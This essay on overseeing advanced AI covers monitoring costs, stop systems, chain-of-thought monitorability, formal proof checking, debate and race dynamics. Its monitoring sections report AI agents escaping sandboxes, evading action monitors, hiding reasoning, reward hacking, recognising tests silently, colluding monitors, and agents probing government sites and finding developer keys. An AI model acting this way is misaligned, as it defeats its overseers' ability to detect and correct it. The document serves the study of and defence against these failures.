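A developer can also save money by monitoring only some of its work. The 20% applies to the computing power that OpenAI monitors, so monitoring half of its work would reduce the overall cost to 10%. Before July 2026, the company mainly monitored what it considered its riskiest work. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out that month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It has since extended monitoring to all use of its frontier models in research.

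### Stopping a run within 35 seconds

An alert prevents harm only if someone or something can act on it in time. OpenAI built a central system, Control Room, to track and stop research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how a job is stopped. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. This can be delayed because the software temporarily stores recent permissions and may not register the change at once. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

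If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the service returns, so an agent can't keep running by disabling the stop system. But this also means a fault in Control Room can interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

Even 35 seconds can matter when many agents work together. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, and in 35 seconds a group that size does about 97 agent-hours of work.

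Control Room shortens only the time after someone decides to stop a job, and deciding can take much longer. On September 20, an agent in training used a configuration mistake to send questions to an outside chatbot, in the case that led OpenAI to pause its most advanced training. According to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours.

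OpenAI has therefore automated the decision to stop a job in one clear case, when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. This makes sense because that event should never happen and software can recognise it reliably. Automatically stopping the job for each of the 500 alerts in the example would interrupt harmless work at least 490 times.

### Translating internal activity into text

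Probes are cheap partly because each one is trained to detect something narrow. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that the probes can detect it as it happens. But they are not designed to reveal problems that nobody has thought to look for.

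*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method developed by Anthropic. The method uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a set of activations into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The researchers train the copies together and reward them when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the first copy has to put useful information into its descriptions to succeed.

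In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it had recognised a test, but its written output didn't mention this. The researchers supported the finding with other methods. A monitor that reads only text would have missed these cases.

The descriptions can be wrong because training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful explanation. A description could help the second copy rebuild the activations and still mislead a human reader, though in practice the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

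The method also takes too much compute to use on everything. If each description took 100 tokens, describing the activity behind every token of the agent's work would mean generating 100 times as many tokens as the agent did, using a model about as large as the agent's own. It is better suited to a later layer, where it can examine a few suspicious moments. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

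### When models write down less of their reasoning

Most monitors still depend on what a model writes. Before acting, a model usually reasons in text, called its chain of thought, which a monitor can search for signs of bad intentions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

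*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight might weaken. AISI has since tracked the properties that monitoring depends on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these properties were weakening by December, some faster than expected.

One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. A model with this ability could make a fairly complicated plan without leaving a written trace, though the test doesn't show that any model does so.

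AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had described this difficulty as reassuring. The difficulty still offers some protection, but less than it did. AISI tested whether models can leave content out when told to, and gave no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use.

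In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Monitoring actions alone is therefore still useful, but it is a poor substitute for monitoring both actions and reasoning.

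The trend will probably continue. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied its causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to model design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase a model's control over what its written reasoning reveals. Wang and colleagues consider both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Since better text prediction is one of the main things developers pay for, preserving visible reasoning might require them to give up some capability.

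Review would also cost more if less of a model's reasoning were visible. In the example, suppose the second monitor had less reasoning to read, found more cases ambiguous and passed on 15% of its cases to people instead of 5%. People would have 1,500 cases to review, and the total cost would rise from $6,500 to $16,500.

Developers can make the problem worse by training a model on its monitor's outputs. If they penalise suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this pressure as one of several threats to monitoring. Another is accidentally letting the reasoning affect a model's score. To keep the monitor useful, developers may have to leave some of its findings out of training, even when using them would be the quickest way to improve the model's behaviour.

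### Blind spots the monitor shares

Having one frontier AI agent monitor another is now typical, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If the two agents learned from much the same data, they may make the same mistakes.

Shared blind spots reduce the value of adding monitors. Suppose one monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If a second monitor misses 10% of those, only 1% get past both. But if it has similar blind spots and misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% get past both. The developer pays the same for the second monitor either way.

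Money may be better spent on a different kind of monitor. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text-reading classifiers picked up different signs of harm, so combining them could give stronger protection than either alone. But a probe needs access to the model's activations, which an outside organisation may not have.

A monitor might also recognise misbehaviour and fail to report it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring of written reasoning to work, and includes such collusion and weak monitors among the threats to them. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 77% of the time.

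### Checking the monitor

The layered system's alerts provide no information about the harmful actions it missed. People could look for those by reading a random sample of all actions, but harmful actions are so rare that a large enough sample would be unaffordable. To rule out ten missed actions in the million with 95% confidence, people would have to read about 26% of the million, since a sample that size has about a 5% chance (0.74 to the tenth power) of including none of the ten. At $10 per action, that would cost $2.6 million, or 26 times as much as the run itself.

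Planting known harmful actions is much cheaper. About 140 of them are enough to measure a catch rate near 90% to within five percentage points, and software can count how many reach the human reviewers. The developer should count them after the last automated layer. If the first monitor flags 90% of the planted actions but the second forwards only half of those, only 45% reach a person.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current work, and has testers try to defeat the system. Simulations are most informative about attacks that resemble them. A high score on simulated attacks may therefore overstate how well the monitor would detect something new, and the developer has to keep inventing tests as its models change.

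Investigating a real incident can cost far more. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face involved about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up. METR spent roughly $400,000 on using AI to analyse this material, Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* That is about $300 per transcript, excluding the investigators' time. The investigators still had doubts about whether the AI had accurately described what the agents did, and could settle them only by checking some of the evidence themselves.

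## Checking scientific and engineering results beyond human ability

A reviewer usually judges an AI system's work by comparing it with what she would have done herself. She can't do that when the system produces a result that no person has managed. She may still be able to check it easily, because recognising a correct answer can take far less work than finding one. How much less work it takes varies enormously between fields. A phone can check the factors of a large number instantly, but doctors may need decades to discover that a drug harms their patients' children.

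### Answers that anyone can recompute

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Checking them takes one multiplication, which is equally convincing whether the factors came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess. The checker doesn't have to trust the source or understand its method.

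The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is almost as easy to check. The conjecture is about maps that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, indicates whether such a map can be undone near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone, so two different inputs never give the same output.

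Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped find a map of three numbers that breaks this rule. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). A student can confirm this with pencil and paper, but finding the map was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao calculates in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that 1,299 coefficients in the determinant had to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the example by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement.

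These checks cover only the answer. If an agent stole computing time to factor a number, multiplying the factors would still give the original number, so a developer who cares how the agent behaved must also monitor the run.

### Formal proofs

A single counterexample refutes a conjecture, but proving a conjecture usually takes an argument that covers infinitely many cases. Someone reading an ordinary proof can miss a mistake in that argument. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Software called a proof assistant then checks the steps, and the one mathematicians use most is Lean.

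To prove on paper that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, adds them, and rewrites the sum as 2(a + b). Lean also needs a definition of "even" and a rule for taking out the common factor. The kernel, a small program at Lean's centre, accepts the proof only if each step follows by a permitted rule from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. An AI system can find the steps by any method, because the kernel applies the same test to all of them.

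Writing proofs in such detail used to take people a great deal of work. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much less work it can now take to check a proof by computer than to read it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which was found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean on November 20, 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that written versions ran to more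 than 250,000 pages. At a page an hour, one mathematician would need 125 working years to read 250,000 pages.

Five days after the release, a team that included Anthropic researchers posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein has been writing a human-readable account with help from AI, but his 265-page draft of November 22 still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

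### Getting the statement right

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what its author intended. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem rules out positive whole-number solutions of a^n + b^n = c^n when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that doesn't exclude it is false, because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3.

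People would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the faulty statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem applies only to numbers that are both above and below 5, Lean will accept a proof of almost anything about them, since no such numbers exist.

Buzzard recommends four tests for AI-written Lean code. The statement in Lean should mean the same as the one in ordinary language, the code should compile, the theorem it establishes should be that statement, and the proof shouldn't depend on a bug in Lean. Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy because Lean's main library already contained a version that experts had vetted. For the classification of finite simple groups, which another company's AI has formalised, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. An expert who read 100 lines an hour would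 need seven working days to read them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups, and he thought the best evidence that they were right was that the AI had proved the theorem.

In October 2026, OpenAI created a need for this kind of checking on a large scale when it published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with some Lean code. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, and Lean's kernel would normally reject a proof with that kind of mistake.

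But even when a paper comes with Lean code, Lean may not have checked its main result. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining theorems to fail his tests, but nobody had yet tested many of them.

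Some of the tests also need more hardware than most reviewers own. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the independent check depended on the developer's help.

### Mistakes in the checker

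In July 2026 Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepted a false proof that the Collatz conjecture is wrong. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", made with AI assistance, which exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too, because of a separate bug (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

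Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers, because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI security tool had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught every one. This only partly answers Paulson, since people had gone looking for those mistakes and nobody had used them to pass off a false theorem. But it shows that the two checkers have different weaknesses, which is the reason to run a second one.

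Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Any proof it accepts is consistent with ordinary set theory, if set theory is itself consistent. It checks Lean's whole main library in about 100 seconds, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Claude wrote both the program and its proof under close human supervision. A fault in con-leche's compiler could still let an error through, so the developers also made a version in a second programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same fault.

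Joachim Breitner, who supervised that work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to. Bugs are a smaller practical problem than mistaken statements, because developers can fix a checker once for everyone, while someone has to read each new theorem's statement. Size may also become a problem, since some Lean users are planning libraries of more than a billion lines, and de Moura says the present method of sending proofs to outside checkers won't scale that far.

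### Two attacks on encryption

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message is authentic, and is intended to withstand quantum computers. Its designers include researchers at Leiden University, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview and one Anthropic researcher, who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, then found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

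Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK at 2^38 steps, about 67 million times fewer than the earlier figure of 2^64. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, and longer keys would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

Checking the attack was easy because it came as a working program. Anyone could run it for a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, which the designers had published as a challenge, and see whether it recovered the secret key. Anthropic sent the designers the attack in June, which gave them weeks to check it before Anthropic published it on July 28. PostQuantum.com reported that they withdrew HAWK the next day.

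The same model also found an attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack needs 2^105 messages encrypted under the secret key, so nobody can run it, and reviewers have to check the mathematics instead. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

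Checking can therefore take longer than discovery, though it doesn't necessarily cost more. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography, checking the claim and preparing the paper. At $200 an hour, 500 hours would cost $100,000, about what the company spent finding the attack. Specialists might have needed less time. But the model can start looking for another attack as soon as it finds one, while the same few people have to check them all. Anthropic says verifying Claude's results has taken the vast majority of the team's time in recent months.

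In *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls verification the new bottleneck. In his experience, models are better at producing results that look real than real ones. He thinks formal proofs could help check attacks that nobody can run, but an expert would still have to confirm that the theorem describes the attack correctly. He also questions how much the AES improvement would be worth if someone worked out every detail. A proof of correctness wouldn't settle that unless the theorem included a realistic measure of the resources the attack needs.

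### Faults that take years to appear

No one can verify a new drug's effects by checking an equation. Doctors began giving the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women in the 1940s, but researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971, when the daughters were in their teens and early twenties. Testing the drug on more patients would not have revealed the cancer much sooner, because the daughters had to grow up before it appeared.

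The number of patients does matter for harms that appear quickly but rarely, because a small trial can miss them by chance, just as Utah's early reviews could miss a rare allergy. Even if a case occurs, the doctors might blame something else. An AI system that designs a thousand promising drugs in an afternoon doesn't shorten these trials, and it leaves the people who run them with a thousand candidates to choose from. In the formula of Catalini and colleagues, a long feedback delay likewise raises the cost of verification.

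Engineers can sometimes shorten the wait by accelerating wear. After two Comet airliners broke apart in the air in 1954, investigators put the body of another Comet in a tank and simulated flights, using water to raise and lower the pressure repeatedly. The test reproduced years of wear in weeks, and the cabin tore open after about 3,000 flights, counting both real and simulated ones. But the investigators already suspected metal fatigue, and an accelerated test speeds up only the kinds of damage its designers think to reproduce. A design unlike anything people have built before may fail in some other way.

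Mathematical proof can cover part of an engineered system. For example, engineers can prove that the program controlling a bridge's motors never issues two conflicting commands, but they can't prove that the motors will carry out those commands or that the steel is as strong as the supplier promised. The checker con-leche has a mild form of the same problem, since its proof covers the algorithm but not the hardware it runs on.

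### How a weak checker can test a strong prover

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how someone with little computing power can check claims made by someone with far more. In an interactive proof, the checker asks unpredictable questions that a dishonest prover is unlikely to answer convincingly.

Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. So if she is right all 20 times, he can be confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

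The same idea works for enormous calculations. Suppose a prover claims that a certain polynomial in 40 variables, added up over every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1, comes to S. Doing the addition directly takes 2^40 evaluations, about a trillion. Instead, the prover sends a polynomial p in the first variable alone, which is supposed to be the sum over the other 39. The checker confirms that

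p(0) + p(1) = S

and then picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value p(r) in the same way. After 40 rounds every variable has a random value, and the checker evaluates the original polynomial just once.

If S is wrong, the prover must send a false p, because the true one would fail the addition check. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so with a random r the prover's next claim is nearly always false too. If the checker picks r from 10^18 possible numbers, the chance that it accepts a wrong S is at most 40 × 3 / 10^18.

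In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on this technique, proved that a checker with modest computing power can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical time. The checker does not have to trust the prover. But the result applies only to exact mathematical questions, and even an honest prover may need that astronomical time. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) gave "doubly efficient" proofs for a large class of calculations. With these proofs, the checker does very little work, and an honest prover does little more work than the calculation itself requires.

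### AI debate

Whether a drug trial was well designed is not an exact mathematical question. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed replacing the calculation with human judgement. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. If an argument has a million steps, the opponent says which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and after 20 rounds the person has a single step to judge. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle the same huge class of problems as in Shamir's theorem.

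Perfect play is a demanding assumption, because an honest debater might need far more computing power than any real system has. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described a further problem, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't tell the judge which step is wrong.

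Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed the demand for computing power in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. One AI system writes out every step of a procedure that people could in principle follow, including the judgements they would make. A second system points to a step it disputes, and a person checks that step. The honest system needs only a little more computing power than the procedure, even against an opponent with far more. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the procedure is.

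These savings depend on strong assumptions. People must be able to write down a procedure that would reach the right answer, which rules out results that a model reaches by something like intuition. They must also judge single steps reliably. If their judgements vary at random, the final answer must not change much when the probabilities of those judgements shift slightly, and the number of judgements needed rises with the square of the answer's sensitivity to such shifts. Training must also produce systems that debate well. Even if these conditions hold, debate does not correct a consistent human bias, because both debaters will learn to exploit it.

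The same three researchers returned to obfuscated arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their newer method, the second system can answer an argument by estimating how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the mistake. Honesty is a winning strategy if there is a sound argument whose conclusion still holds when those estimates are slightly wrong. It isn't yet known whether most important scientific questions have such arguments, and a long argument in which every step is essential may not qualify.

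Experiments give debate limited support. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people judge answers to questions about stories they couldn't read. The judges were right 88% of the time with a debate between two models, compared with 60% without one. But the debaters could give them evidence by quoting the story. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. A superhuman proof or design is more like those tasks, because the judge can see all of it without understanding it.

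Even a successful debate leaves some errors. The argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) therefore applies only to work that can tolerate some mistakes. This condition allows research with many small experiments but rules out a single irreversible decision.

### A matter of price, or beyond any price

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks discussions of AI oversight focus too much on actions that no human could ever understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that the more common difficulty will be a shortage of human time. People could understand almost any single action if they investigated it for long enough, but an AI system takes too many actions for them to investigate each one that thoroughly. On this view, techniques such as debate are useful because they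 improve oversight without requiring more human time.

Suppose a developer has $10 million to oversee a million actions. That is $10 per action, enough for a person to glance at each one. But if a check as thorough as the one on the AES attack costs $100,000, the whole budget would pay for only 100 of them. An action that people could understand with a month of work would then still go through with only a glance.

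Shlegeris describes two ways that review can fall short. A developer may be unable to afford enough reviews, or the reviews may arrive too late, leaving agents idle. Adding reviewers solves the first problem but may do little to reduce the delay. He also suggests that if larger models learn more from each human judgement, developers might do better to train them on fewer, much more careful judgements.

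He concedes that overseeing some actions would cost more than the entire project, and that these might as well be impossible to check. He expected such actions to matter less because he thought much of the danger would come from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people. The cryptography results fit his account well, since ordinary researchers did check the AES attack after spending a month on it. His assumption that the models aren't much smarter than people looks weaker in mathematics, where AI has now proved results that people could not. Checking mathematical results with little effort depends on formal proof, which most other fields lack.

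In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky takes the opposing view that no output of an advanced AI is both powerful enough to make the world safe and simple enough for people to check before they use it. He compares people to a medieval reader shown the plans for an air conditioner. The reader could study every part and still not see why the air would come out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody knew yet.

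The medieval reader could build the machine and feel the cold air, and so test part of the design without understanding the theory. But refrigerators and air conditioners used CFCs for more than forty years before chemists realised, in 1974, that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Reviewers in 1930 would probably have missed this on any budget, because the relevant chemistry was not yet known. This is good evidence that some faults cannot be found at a given time, even when the designers are honest humans.

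Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest designer who trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test of its answers will find, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. Finding the backdoor is still possible in principle, but it would take as much computation as breaking the cryptography.

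A developer can reject any AI result that doesn't come with a formal proof, a test that anyone can run, or a long enough trial. It would then reject some drugs and designs that work, and a competitor with a lower standard could sell them first.

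## What changes when one body decides instead of many

A developer that checks its AI carefully takes on all the extra work itself, while its competitors may do none. At OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring, a company that monitored everything would need 14.4 months to do what a rival that monitored nothing could do in 12, if progress depended only on computing power. A single body with power over all developers could remove that disadvantage, but no competitor could then make up for the body's mistakes or resist its abuses.

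### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to describe competitive pressure on safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

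Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race, so teams gain little from cutting corners. The other important number, enmity (e), measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that five teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 all take full precautions, so each has a 20% chance of finishing first. If one team cuts its safety to 0.6, its chance of finishing first rises to about 60%. Its system would then have a 40% chance of causing a disaster, but the team's chance of finishing first without a disaster still rises from 20% to 36%. The other teams have the same incentive, so teams keep cutting safety until none would gain by cutting further.

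That point is easiest to find when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ, and finishing first is worth s × e more to it than losing. In return, it accepts an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

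If μ is larger than en, every team takes full precautions. With the numbers above, s is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. With two teams, it ends in disaster 50% of the time. The other columns below come from the formulas for better-informed teams, all for μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
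| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Disaster is less likely with less enmity and fewer teams. The race is safest when no team knows any capability, even its own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by taking fewer precautions. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning each other's makes no difference in the table at e = 1 and lowers the risk at e = 0.5. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. Publishing more about progress can therefore lower the risk when the lead is large and raise it when the race is close.

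Merging teams doesn't always reduce the chance of disaster. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 5, e = 0.5), the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take big risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In this model, a team without rivals would take full precautions, because the only reason to skip them is to finish first. This makes a sole developer look safer than it should, because real precautions take money and time even when nobody else is racing, and a real developer can believe its system is safer than it is. The loser in the model also has nothing to sell, whereas the second-best AI company can still earn a great deal. I would not take any of the percentages as a forecast.

 

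The model's basic structure is more useful than its numbers. If all five teams took full precautions, each would still have a 20% chance of finishing first, and there would be no disaster. A minimum safety standard for every team would therefore put no team at a disadvantage. This is a good argument for a common rule, which a licensing body could enforce without becoming the only developer.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

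OpenAI slowed its own development without such a rule. After one of its agents reached an outside chatbot on September 20, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and work in which they used tools. ChatGPT and the company's paid services for developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more alignment measures, even though the old run already penalised escapes.

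OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to pause again. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

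A company that cared only about finishing first would have kept training, so the pause counts against the simplest reading of the race model. But it is weak evidence, because the pause ended within a week of its announcement and followed a failure that had already embarrassed the company, at a time when lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down. The two-week pause in the summer had a firmer basis. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own safety policy had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and it is most tempted to do so when a rival is close.

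Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's stricter security for research took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training after its own incidents, according to 北京商报.

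Longer slowdowns would be harder for a company to bear alone. Earlier in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that AI companies might need to slow development as AI took over more research and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). A short pause is unlikely to reverse either trend.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down together

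Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a collective slowdown about two weeks before OpenAI announced its pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to help build its own successors, which could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

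That timetable is his judgement, and the essay doesn't derive it from data. His argument about timing is easier to assess. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to show how agents go wrong. Researchers now have plenty to study, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic committed to this step alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that each side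 can verify what the other does.

Embedded evaluators make sense as a first step because they barely slow a company down, and competitors have no reason to trust a promise to slow down that nobody can check. The second step would supply the common minimum that the race model lacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

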